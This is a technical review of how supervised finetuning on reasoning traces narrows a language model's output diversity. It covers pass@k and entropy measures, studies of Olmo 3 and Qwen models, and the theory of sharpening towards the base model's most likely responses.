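# Why supervised finetuning on reasoning traces makes a language model's answers less varied: sharpening, memorisation and other explanations

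## Background: finetuning on worked solutions and how variety is measured

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further for particular uses. For mathematics, programming and other tasks that take several steps, they often use supervised finetuning (SFT) on reasoning traces, which are written solutions that work step by step to a final answer. The finetuned model usually solves more problems on the first try than the base model (the model before finetuning), but it also tends to give much the same solution each time it gets the same problem. Researchers have offered several explanations for this loss of variety, and comparing them takes some care because "variety" can mean several things.

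### The output distribution

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a prompt x it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampler draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities along the way, which Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, write in this form:

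π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A model's output distribution assigns a probability to every response the model could give. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with length, so researchers can't list them all. Instead, they sample from the distribution by giving the model the same problem 16 or 100 times and comparing the responses.

Each response to a reasoning problem contains a trace, which *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) defines as the problem, a sequence of intermediate steps and a final guess. Some traces are three lines of arithmetic. The long ones studied in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Yeo, Tong and colleagues, 2025) contain abandoned approaches, new attempts and checks for mistakes in earlier steps.

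### How supervised finetuning works

SFT needs a set of problems, each with a trace to imitate. At every position in the trace, the training program reads off the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next, then adjusts the model's parameters to raise it. The quantity that training lowers is the cross-entropy loss. For a problem x with trace y it is

L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

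which is the same as −log π(y | x). A token at probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss and a token at 0.9 adds 0.11. Only a token at probability 1 adds nothing.

*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) works through a single update. Suppose four tokens could come next, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the trace contains the third. With a step size of one, the update adds 0.8 to the third token's logit (the raw score behind its probability) and subtracts 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 from the other three. The probabilities become roughly 0.26, 0.22, 0.43 and 0.09. All three alternatives become less likely, including any that would have led to an equally good solution, because the loss depends only on the token in the trace.

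The traces can come from people, from another model or from the model itself. People wrote the solutions in MATH, a much-used collection of competition problems. A stronger model that supplies traces is known as a teacher. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model, finetuned its reasoning version on about 2.3 million traces from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, according to Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* Yeo and colleagues also used teachers, drawing between 32 and 256 candidate solutions per problem and keeping those with the right final answer. In the self-training procedure that Huang and colleagues analyse, the model writes several responses to each prompt, a score that depends only on the model itself picks out the best, and SFT then trains the model on the picks. For most problems a dataset holds only one trace or a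 handful, as Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*

Many developers follow SFT with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model trains on its own responses instead of supplied traces. The model samples several solutions to a problem, a checker scores each one by comparing its final answer with the known answer, and the update makes higher-scoring solutions more probable. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares each solution's score with the average for the group of solutions to that problem. If all the solutions are right or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the problem produces no update.

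### Pass@k

The most common yardstick is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses to a problem is correct. If one response is correct with probability p, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for a single problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a benchmark score is the average of this over its problems.

Because pass@1 is an average over problems, two models can have the same pass@1 but different pass@k. Suppose there are two problems. Model A solves each one half the time, while model B always solves the first and never solves the second. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. With four tries, model A fails every try at a given problem with probability 1/16, so its pass@4 is about 0.94. Model B's score stays at 0.5 however many tries it gets.

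Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, compare a more extreme pair of models. One behaves like B, and the other gives the correct answer to each problem a probability of 0.1. The second model is right a fifth as often on a single try, but it is slightly ahead at seven tries (0.52 against 0.5), and its pass@k approaches 1 as k grows. They also prove that this reversal can't happen on a single problem, because a higher p then means a higher pass@k for every k. So if pass@1 rises during training while pass@k falls, the model must have become worse at some problems as it became better at others.

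Dang and colleagues turn this into an inequality. Averaged over problems, and for k of at least 2,

pass@k ≤ 1 − [(1 − mean of p)² + variance of p]^(k/2)

Models A and B have the same mean, 0.5. Model A has zero variance, and its score at k = 4 equals its ceiling of 0.94. Model B has a variance of 0.25, which lowers its ceiling at k = 4 to 0.75, still above its true score.

In practice p is unknown. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator that most later work uses. For n sampled responses, c of them correct, the estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of k-sized subsets with no correct response. Using c/n in place of p gives an estimate that is biased low. With one correct response in ten, it gives a pass@5 of 0.41, compared with 0.5 from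 the estimator above.

Pass@k is only an indirect measure of variety. A model that solved each problem with the same wording on every attempt would score 1 at every k.

### Entropy and temperature

Entropy measures the spread of a distribution directly. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one outcome has all the probability and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the four-token example above has an entropy of 1.28, and four equally likely tokens would have 1.39.

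Work on SFT often reports entropy as an average over token positions, which can mislead. The average gives a word that only changes the phrasing the same weight as a word that commits the solution to a method, so it can rise while the number of distinct solutions falls. *Learning While Staying Curious* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a rapid collapse of token entropy during SFT, but its own results show entropy of 0.15 for the base model and 0.31 after ordinary SFT.

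The sampler divides every logit by the temperature, τ, before converting the logits to probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling. At τ = 0.5 the four-token example becomes 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03. At τ = 2 it becomes 0.33, 0.28, 0.23 and 0.16. The ranking never changes, and entropy rises with τ. In their 2021 work on code, Chen and colleagues found that one model did best at a temperature of 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, where more varied samples help. A fair before-and-after comparison must therefore hold temperature fixed or tune it for each model. Karouzos and colleagues held it fixed, sampling every model at 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0.

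### Kinds of variety

Suppose a problem asks for 15% of 80. One solution multiplies 0.15 by 80. Another takes a tenth of 80 and adds half of that. Both reach the same final answer, 12, by different steps. A third solution might multiply 80 by 0.15, which differs from the first in little except wording. Researchers have separate measures for differences in steps and differences in wording.

| What varies | A usual measure |
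|---|---|
| Final answers | Share of distinct answers among the samples |
| Solution steps | Share of distinct sequences of arithmetic operations |
| Meaning | Distance between embeddings, lists of numbers that a second model computes so that similar texts lie close together |
| Wording | Share of distinct n-grams, runs of n consecutive words |

To compare the steps in solutions, researchers first remove the prose. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (2025) reduces a sentence about selling 9 eggs at $2 each to 9 × 2 = 18. To measure variety in meaning, Karouzos and colleagues add the Vendi score, which gives the effective number of different responses. For sixteen samples, the score is 1 if they are all alike and 16 if they have nothing in common.

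Some loss of variety comes from improved accuracy. When a problem has one right answer, two different answers include at least one mistake, so a model that makes fewer mistakes will give fewer different answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measure variety both over all the samples and over the correct ones alone, and they count only a drop among the correct samples as genuine narrowing. They also delete the reasoning before measuring, so their figures cover only the text of the final answer.

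The usual measures of wording and meaning are poor at detecting a change of method. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) recruited 17 annotators to judge whether pairs of correct solutions took the same approach. Two annotators judged each of 80 pairs, a small sample, and agreed on 80% of them. Distances based on word pairs and on embeddings erred in both directions, sometimes rating two solutions by the same method as further apart than two by different methods. This was partly because solutions share material such as restated conditions and set-up, since about 61% of the words overlapped across correct solutions at the median problem. Light rewording was also enough to push same-method pairs further apart than different-method pairs. For larger studies, Lee and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.2 sort solutions by approach, and it matched the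 human labels on 85% of the pairs.

### Why variety is useful

Variety is most clearly useful in repeated sampling, where a user draws many solutions and then uses a proof checker or software tests to find a good one, or takes a majority vote over the final answers. None of these methods can select a correct solution that is missing from the samples, so pass@k is an upper limit on their accuracy. Lee and colleagues found that such methods helped more when the candidate solutions took different approaches.

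Later RL also depends on variety. If models A and B are trained with GRPO, with eight solutions sampled per problem, model A produces a mixture of right and wrong answers more than 99% of the time, and every mixture leads to an update. Model B never produces a mixture, so it gets no update from either problem. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) looked for the post-SFT score that best predicts how models rank after RL. When they varied the amount of SFT data and the number of passes over it for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the rank correlation was 0.95 for pass@64 and 0.75 for pass@1.

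That is a correlation, and pass@64 reflects accuracy as well as variety. Chen, Liu and Meng (2026) ran a more direct test in *SED-SFT*, changing the SFT loss to encourage diversity at selected tokens. Scores after RL rose modestly, by 2.06 points on one model and 1.20 on another. Encouraging variety indiscriminately seems to help little. When Wang and colleagues added a bonus for entropy at every token during SFT, average accuracy on mathematics slipped from 48.5% to 48.1%.

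### Narrowing and its explanations

Narrowing is the observation that, after SFT, the output distribution puts more probability on fewer responses. Sharpening and memorisation are explanations of it, although researchers use the terms loosely, and Nguyen and colleagues give "sharpening" as a name for the observation itself.

According to the sharpening explanation, SFT reduces variety by shifting probability towards the responses to which the base model already gave the highest probability or rating.

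The memorisation explanation is that the model fits the particular texts or rules in its training set instead of learning something that transfers. Its responses then vary less because they keep to those texts and their template. The explanation takes its slogan from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025).

Chen, Raventós and colleagues attribute the reduced variety to the cross-entropy loss, which can go lower as long as the training token has a probability below 1. The model becomes nearly certain of one answer per problem, even when that answer is wrong.

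Nguyen and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to choice points, where a trace has several valid continuations and the preceding text does not determine which one to take. A model trained on one continuation at each point learns to choose based on irrelevant cues and stops producing the other continuations.

Dang and colleagues had already presented the first two explanations together in their review of related work. They cited Huang and colleagues for sharpening, and Yeo and colleagues and Chu and colleagues for overfitting and memorisation.

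A measure of spread cannot distinguish between those two explanations. Suppose a base model uses four methods on a problem, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and after SFT one method has probability 0.97 and the rest have 0.01 each. Entropy falls from 1.28 to 0.17 nats whichever method becomes dominant. If it is the one the base model used most often, sharpening fits. If it is the fourth method, and every training trace used that method, sharpening towards the most likely response does not fit. Memorisation might, provided the model also does badly on problems unlike those it trained on. When the training traces come from the model itself, most of them will probably use its most common method, and then both explanations predict that the same method becomes dominant.

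## How much variety is lost, and when

Researchers had noticed the loss of variety by 2021, when Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues published *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. According to Dang and colleagues, the paper found that pass@1 kept improving as a model trained on GSM8K, while pass@k started to fall soon after training began. Later studies have followed the loss through longer training and several training stages. They disagree about its size, and one finds that SFT increases the variety of correct solutions.

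### Ten epochs of school mathematics

Dang and colleagues trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B (roughly 2 billion parameters) and Qwen-2.5-0.5B (roughly half a billion), for ten epochs, or full passes over the data. The data was 30,000 reworded problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets, each with a worked solution. They saved checkpoints (copies of the model) during training and sampled 100 traces per test problem from each checkpoint.

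Pass@1 rose for as long as training continued. Pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier and then fell, as Chen, Raventós and colleagues also found on MATH. The fall can be modest. For Qwen on GSM8K, pass@8 fell from 0.760 at the best checkpoint to 0.737 at the last, and pass@2 fell from 0.565 to 0.547. Dang and colleagues had already picked the best temperature between 0.8 and 1.8 for these figures, so sampling at a higher temperature does not close the gap.

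They also compared Gemma's 100 traces for each GSM8K problem by counting distinct final answers, counting distinct sequences of arithmetic operations, and measuring how similar the traces' embeddings were. Variety fell on all three measures during training, until the model put most of its probability on a single trace per problem. The comparison includes wrong traces, so fewer mistakes could explain some of this fall. The drop in pass@k is better evidence of a real loss, because removing mistakes can't lower pass@k.

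Most of the correct answers had become rare but had not disappeared. At Qwen's last checkpoint, the correct answer was among the model's eight most probable answers on 87.8% of problems, but eight ordinary samples contained it on only 73.7%, because the samples kept repeating the few most probable answers.

### How pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls

The upper limit on pass@k from the previous section is exact for two tries. The chance that both tries fail is a square, and the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, so over a whole benchmark

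pass@2 = 1 − (mean error rate)² − variance of the error rate

Suppose finetuning lowers the mean error rate from 0.50 to 0.45 and raises its variance across problems from 0.10 to 0.16. Pass@1 rises from 0.50 to 0.55, but pass@2 falls from 0.65 to 0.64.

Gemma's average error rate on GSM8K fell during training, but its error rates on individual problems moved towards 0 and 1, which raised their variance. Dang and colleagues attribute this to the model settling on one guess per problem, so that nearly all its tries succeed or nearly all fail, depending on whether the guess is right. They got the same result from a linear classifier that sorts points into two groups, so the pattern can appear without any language or reasoning traces.

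But a higher variance does not prove that variety has fallen. If two problems have success rates of 0.5 and 0.1, and training raises the first to 0.9 and leaves the second unchanged, the variance rises from 0.04 to 0.16, yet pass@2 improves from 0.47 to 0.59. Variance is also a poor guide to pass@k when k is large. With 32 tries, a model fails to solve a problem 19% of the time if its success rate is 5%, and 72% of the time if it is 1%, but the difference between those two rates barely affects the variance.

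### A weaker effect in a larger model

Because training and testing on GSM8K alone is narrow, Dang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five epochs on OpenThoughts-114k, a set of mathematics, science and programming questions with traces by DeepSeek-R1. They tested it on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition, sampling 40 traces per problem.

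This time pass@k never fell. Pass@1 rose steadily, while pass@16 and pass@32 rose quickly at first and then more slowly. The share of distinct answers fell. With only 30 problems, each problem is worth more than three percentage points, so the slowdown is weak evidence of lost variety. The fall in distinct answers may also partly reflect better accuracy.

### Three lines of training from one base model

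Karouzos and colleagues looked at more stages of training and more kinds of task. The developers of Olmo 3 released checkpoints from three lines of training, all starting from the same 7-billion-parameter base model:

- The Think line starts with SFT on reasoning traces from two teachers.
- The Instruct line takes the Think model after SFT and finetunes it again, on about 2.2 million examples that come from more sources and contain no reasoning traces.
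- The six RL-Zero models go directly from the base model to RL.

After SFT, both Think and Instruct go through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, and then through RL.

The tests covered 15 tasks, including mathematics, programming, summaries, stories and contested questions, with 16 responses per prompt. Karouzos and colleagues used four measures: variety of wording, distance between embeddings, the Vendi score, and how much responses contradict one another according to a separate classifier. The table gives the embedding distance, which is the average cosine distance between the embeddings of two responses to the same prompt. It is 0 if all the responses have the same embedding.

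| Task | Base | Think after SFT | Think, final | Instruct after SFT | Instruct, final | RL-Zero, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.061 | 0.051 | 0.105 | 0.078 | 0.154 |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 | 0.107 | 0.122 | 0.179 | 0.101 | 0.181 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 0.411 | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.112 | 0.093 | 0.421 |
| XSum (news summaries) | 0.451 | 0.090 | 0.092 | 0.282 | 0.081 | 0.436 |
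| WritingPrompts (stories) | 0.540 | 0.240 | 0.199 | 0.276 | 0.202 | 0.543 |

On average across the 15 tasks, Think lost 62% of the base model's distance at SFT and another 4 percentage points at DPO, then regained 4 at RL. Instruct lost 38% at SFT, another 23 points at DPO and 5 at RL. Think ended with 38% of the original distance and Instruct with 34%.

Earlier work attributed the loss of variety to particular methods. According to Karouzos and colleagues, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony and colleagues, 2024) traced the loss in creative tasks to the reward step. In Olmo 3, the effect of a method depended heavily on the training that came before it. DPO removed little variety from Think, which had little left by that stage. RL slightly increased the variety of Think's responses on average, but on GSM8K it cut Instruct's distance from 0.141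 to 0.078.

SFT had opposite effects at different points. Instruct's SFT began from the already narrowed Think model and raised the distance on GSM8K from 0.061 to 0.105. The distance among correct answers also rose, from 0.060 to 0.098, so mistakes do not account for the whole increase. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the increase to the wider range of sources in the Instruct data. That is plausible, but the Instruct examples also lack reasoning traces, and no experiment varied only the number of sources.

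Answers sometimes became more varied in wording while becoming more similar in meaning. On WritingPrompts, the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while the distance between embeddings, which reflects differences in meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. On GSM8K both measures fell.

### How little the RL-only models lost

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's distance on average. A model rewarded for following instructions kept 99%, and one rewarded for working code kept 88%.

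These models had also learned much less than Think. On GSM8K they solved between 50% and 61% of problems on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. We would expect a model that has hardly changed on a task to keep its variety.

One RL-Zero model did learn a task well. After a longer run of RL on code, it solved HumanEval problems in about 67% of its attempts. With an embedding designed for code, the distance between its correct programs was 0.124, almost the same as Think's 0.126 and below the base model's 0.168. This is one model on one task, but it suggests that the 93% average is partly due to how little most of the RL-Zero models improved.

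### Removing bad answers

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues also measured variety among correct answers alone. For the final Think model on GSM8K, the distance between responses fell by 0.121 overall and by 0.085 among correct ones, so about 70% of the loss remained when only correct answers were counted. Their own summary figures for mathematics are a little lower, at 57% to 64%. They report 83% for following instructions, 38% for MBPP (another set of programming tasks) and less than 10% for HumanEval.

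These shares are approximate because the distance among correct answers can be calculated only for prompts with at least two correct responses. A weak model has fewer such prompts than a strong one, so the base model's figure leaves out many of the harder problems included in Think's.

Even a large loss of distance does not always lower pass@k. Between the base model and Think after SFT, pass@16 rose from 50.3% to 59.5% on MATH geometry and from 75.6% to 78.8% on MATH algebra, though some of the MATH test text also appears in the training data, which may have helped. On GSM8K, every model scored between 94% and 97%. But pass@16 fell from 28.5% to 21.5% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Karouzos and colleagues found that majority voting lowered accuracy there because the models had converged on the misconceptions.

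The remaining variety still mattered for majority voting on mathematics. RL-Zero-Math and a Think model answering without its reasoning both got about 49% of MATH algebra problems right on the first try. RL-Zero-Math's correct answers were about twice as varied, and it gained 15 points from a majority vote over 16 responses, while the Think model gained 7.

### Switching off the reasoning

A Think model writes a long trace before its answer, and this format might itself make the answers more similar. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by starting each response with an empty reasoning block, so that the model answered directly.

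On GSM8K the final Think model's distance barely changed, from 0.051 to 0.052, while accuracy fell by 18 points. On HumanEval the distance fell from 0.117 to 0.060. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights and that changing the format does not undo it.

Summaries are an exception. Their variety rose when Think answered without reasoning, although the paper says that variety did not recover on any task. On XSum the distance rose from 0.092 to 0.167. On TL;DR, which asks for summaries of Reddit posts, it doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got worse. A language model judge preferred Think's TL;DR summary to the reference 38% of the time with reasoning, but only 12.5% of the time without it. The extra variety may therefore come largely from bad summaries. The evidence that the format is not responsible is much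 stronger for mathematics and code.

### A study in which SFT adds correct solutions

Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, found what looks like the opposite. They compared Qwen2.5 base models with versions trained by RL, by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's traces, and by SFT followed by RL. For each competition problem, they sampled 256 traces, separated the correct from the incorrect, and grouped traces that shared enough short runs of characters. They counted each group as one distinct solution.

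The table gives the average number of groups per problem, with separate rows for correct and incorrect solutions. AMC is another school mathematics competition. The HumanEval rows are for 7-billion-parameter models with 128 samples per problem, and the other rows are for 1.5-billion-parameter models.

| Test | Base | RL only | SFT | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, correct | 4.4 | 3.3 | 22.2 | 22.5 |
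| AIME 2024, incorrect | 88.2 | 46.1 | 82.2 | 22.6 |
| AIME 2025, correct | 4.4 | 2.3 | 14.4 | 7.0 |
| AIME 2025, incorrect | 97.1 | 41.1 | 67.2 | 16.5 |
| AMC 2023, correct | 15.1 | 8.0 | 26.4 | 16.8 |
| AMC 2023, incorrect | 52.3 | 21.0 | 36.1 | 7.6 |
| HumanEval, correct | 23.6 | 5.8 | 48.9 | 26.6 |
| HumanEval, incorrect | 54.4 | 4.6 | 8.4 | 3.5 |

SFT raised the number of distinct correct solutions on every test, by a factor of five on AIME 2024. RL on the base model reduced the number of distinct solutions, both correct and incorrect, but especially incorrect ones. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches new ways to solve problems and RL then removes the bad ones, which would explain why developers get good results from SFT followed by RL.

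The total number of groups, counting both kinds, rises after SFT on AIME 2024, from 92.6 to 104.4, but falls on the other three tests, including from 78.0 to 57.3 on HumanEval. By this count, overall variety fell on those three tests because SFT replaced many distinct wrong solutions with fewer distinct right ones.

In a second analysis, Matsutani and colleagues looked at individual steps. They split the traces into sentences, sorted the sentences into 2,000 types by their embeddings, and ranked the types by how often each model used them. Frequency fell roughly exponentially with rank. RL made the decline about 2.5 times as steep, while SFT made it about a third as steep, so the SFT model spread its sentences over many more types.

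This measure reflects variety within traces as much as between them. If a model wrote the same long trace 256 times, and that trace contained 200 types of sentence, the curve would be as flat as for a single copy. The traces became much longer after SFT on DeepSeek-R1's output, so a flatter curve is weak evidence that repeated attempts differ more.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they use different starting points. Dang and colleagues compared late SFT checkpoints with earlier ones, the first taken after one epoch. Matsutani and colleagues compared a finished model with its base model. If pass@32 were 0.5 for the base model, 0.8 after two epochs and 0.7 after ten, the first comparison would correctly show a loss and the second would correctly show a gain.

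However, Karouzos and colleagues also compared their models with the base model and still found a large loss. The choice of teacher doesn't easily explain the difference between the studies' results either, because DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces for Matsutani and colleagues' SFT models and some of the traces for Olmo 3. A more likely reason is that the studies measured variety differently.

A count of distinct correct solutions grows with the number of correct samples, while an average distance between solutions does not. Suppose a hypothetical base model is right 20 times in 256 tries and produces 10 distinct solutions, and after SFT it is right 120 times and produces 24. The count has more than doubled, but the number of distinct solutions per correct try has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2. Matsutani and colleagues report raw counts, so the increase they found could occur even if correct solutions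 became more alike. Greater accuracy can't fully explain the increase, however, because RL also raises pass@1, and in their data it lowered the number of distinct correct solutions.

The studies also compared different parts of the output. Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning and compared the remaining text, whereas Matsutani and colleagues compared whole traces. Two traces might contain different false starts but settle on the same method and end with the same short write-up. They would look different in Matsutani's comparison and nearly identical in Karouzos's.

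Differences in length make this worse. Matsutani and colleagues let the finetuned models write up to 16,000 tokens, but the smaller mathematics base models could handle only 4,096. Other similarity thresholds and a measure based on shared words gave similar results, but these checks still depend on wording, which Lee and colleagues found to be a poor guide to the method a trace uses. A better test would have people sort correct traces by method, with equal numbers from the base model and from each of several SFT checkpoints.

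The number of epochs clearly matters in Dang and colleagues' main experiment, where variety falls as the same model trains longer on the same data. Comparing epochs across experiments is harder. Their OpenThoughts run was half as long and showed a milder effect, but it also used a larger model, different data and a harder test. Matsutani and colleagues trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on a single trace per problem, and even after five epochs it produced more distinct correct solutions than the base model. They did not track the count from epoch to epoch.

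The loss of variety may depend on both the source of the training data and the difficulty of the test. Dang and colleagues' main experiment trained on reworded problems from the same benchmarks used for testing, while DeepSeek-R1's traces taught small models a style of reasoning that they had rarely produced before. In Olmo 3, SFT on traces kept 36% of the base model's distance on GSM8K and 54% on the harder MATH geometry problems. On AIME, where the small base model seldom succeeds, a strong teacher can add many correct solutions. On GSM8K, the Olmo base model already solves 95% of the problems within 16 tries, so SFT can add little.

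## The sharpening explanation

Huang and colleagues developed the theory behind the sharpening explanation to explain how a model can improve by training on its own output, without outside feedback. Such training can't create information that the model lacks, but they argue that a model may be better at recognising good responses than at producing them, and that training can use the first ability to improve the second.

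### Self-reward

A self-reward is a score that the base model assigns to a response without help from an answer key, a person or another model. The model might grade the response when prompted to, or the score might be the share of its own samples that reach the same final answer. Huang and colleagues define sharpening as any process that moves a model towards responses with higher self-reward. Most of their mathematics uses the simplest case, in which the score is the log-probability of the whole response:

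r(y | x) = log π_base(y | x)

A fully sharpened model would always give the response to which the base model assigns the highest probability. This definition doesn't refer to correctness, so whether more probable responses are also better has to be tested empirically.

Scoring a given response only requires adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, but finding the highest-scoring response is much harder. Huang and colleagues show that this search is NP-hard in the worst case, which means no known method solves every instance efficiently.

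Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, can miss the most likely response. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. After A there are two equally likely continuations, so each of those responses has probability 0.3. After B there is only one, so that response has probability 0.4. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a response with probability 0.3. If a response has more than half the total probability, greedy decoding always produces it, because each of its tokens must have a probability above one half given the tokens before it.

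### Training on the best of several samples

The SFT version of sharpening samples N responses to each prompt from the model, then trains the model on the highest-scoring one. A user could get the same effect by drawing N samples every time and keeping the best, but training requires this search only once.

Suppose a base model gives three responses to a problem, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and we draw two samples and keep the more probable one for SFT. We keep the first response if it appears at least once, so its share rises to 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. We keep the third only if it appears both times, so its share falls to 0.2² = 0.04. The second gets the remaining 0.21. If SFT reproduces these shares exactly, entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.67 nats. A second round gives the same result as keeping the most probable of four samples from the base model.

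Sharpening can also be done with RL, by maximising the expected self-reward minus a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the base model. With log-probability as the reward, the best solution raises every base probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the results to sum to 1. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) describes power sampling, which aims for the same kind of distribution without training.

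| Procedure | First | Second | Third | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| Likelier of two samples | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Likeliest of four samples | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.002 | 0.24 |
| Power of 2 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| Power of 2.7 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.71 |

The two procedures give different results when the top responses are almost equally likely. Keeping the likelier sample uses only the ranking of the responses, while raising the probabilities to a power also depends on their ratios. If the base probabilities were 0.41, 0.39 and 0.20, keeping the likelier of two samples would give the first response 65% of the time and the second 31%. Squaring the probabilities and renormalising would give 47% and 42%. This is why only the guarantees for the RL version, not those for the SFT version, require the most likely response to lead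 by some margin.

### Whole traces and final answers

A reasoning model's response contains a trace and an answer, and sharpening whole responses can have a different effect from sharpening answers alone. Suppose two traces, each with probability 0.3, lead to the answer 12, and a third, with probability 0.4, leads to 15. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses lowers the chance of answering 12 from 0.60 to 0.53, and raising them to higher powers brings that chance closer to zero. Arzhantsev and colleagues propose adding up the probabilities for each answer and then sharpening the totals. Squaring the totals raises the chance of answering 12 from 0.60 to 0.69.

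The choice of self-reward also affects how much variety remains, so sharpening doesn't have to remove alternative methods. If the self-reward is agreement with the majority answer, both traces leading to 12 get the same score, so neither is selected over the other. If it is the likelihood of the whole response, the more likely trace scores higher and eventually replaces the other.

### Coverage and the theorems

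Sampling can find the most likely response only if the base model produces it reasonably often. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of

1 / π_base(y* | x)

where y* is the most likely response. A prompt whose best response has probability 0.5 contributes 2 to the average, and one whose best response has probability 0.01 contributes 100. A few prompts with very spread-out responses can therefore dominate it.

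Their main theorem says how many samples the SFT version needs in total. The goal is a model that gives the most likely response with probability at least 1 − δ, on all but a fraction ε of prompts. Apart from constants and a term for the chance of failure, the number is

C × log|Π| × log(1/δ) / (δε²)

where C is the coverage coefficient and |Π| is the number of models that training could choose from. A second theorem shows that, in the worst case, no method that only samples and scores responses can do much better for a fixed δ. An RL method that deliberately explores unusual responses can avoid the dependence on coverage, but only if the set of possible models has a suitable structure.

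The theorem also assumes that some available model reproduces the best-of-N distribution, and that training finds the best fit. The theorem is harder to apply to long traces. A trace of 500 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of about 10⁻²³, which is too low to expect to sample it twice. Huang and colleagues address this by extending their results to responses whose log-probability is close to the maximum. A model sharpened in this looser sense could still vary a good deal among those responses.

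### Gains from sharpening in practice

Huang and colleagues first tested whether likelihood is a useful score. They sampled up to 50 responses per prompt from seven models, including four from Microsoft's Phi family, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, and kept the most likely one. The tasks were GSM8K, MATH, logic puzzles from ProntoQA, and college biology, physics and chemistry questions. The most likely sample beat an ordinary sample for every model and task. It beat greedy decoding less consistently, but every model improved on greedy decoding in at least one task. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 samples.

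Llama-3.2-3B sometimes got worse as N grew, because a weak model's likelihoods are a poor guide to the quality of its answers. GPT-3.5 got worse on GSM8K because short responses tend to have higher total probability, so selecting on it favoured answers with too little reasoning. Dividing the log-probability by length, or taking a majority vote, generally worked better.

They then trained models on the most likely of 50 samples for four promising combinations of model and task. The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over the original model's greedy answers.

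| Model | Task | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | MATH | 19.2% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | ProntoQA | 12.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | GSM8K | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 8.9% |

These figures are probably too favourable, since they come from the best checkpoint of each run and from combinations that had already done well without training. They still support the claim that training can replace the search. They provide less evidence about variety, because the training experiments measured accuracy and likelihood.

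### Repeated self-improvement

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tracked variety directly, using the model's own judgement as the score. Its central measure is the generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy of the responses a model approves minus the accuracy of all its responses. If 40% of all its responses are correct and 46% of the approved ones are correct, the gap is 6 percentage points.

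They ran the procedure repeatedly on Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. In each round, a model answered GSM8K questions, reasoned about whether each answer was correct, and trained on those it approved. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for every model size. For the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@k rose over the rounds for small k and fell for large k. The same pattern appeared on MATH.

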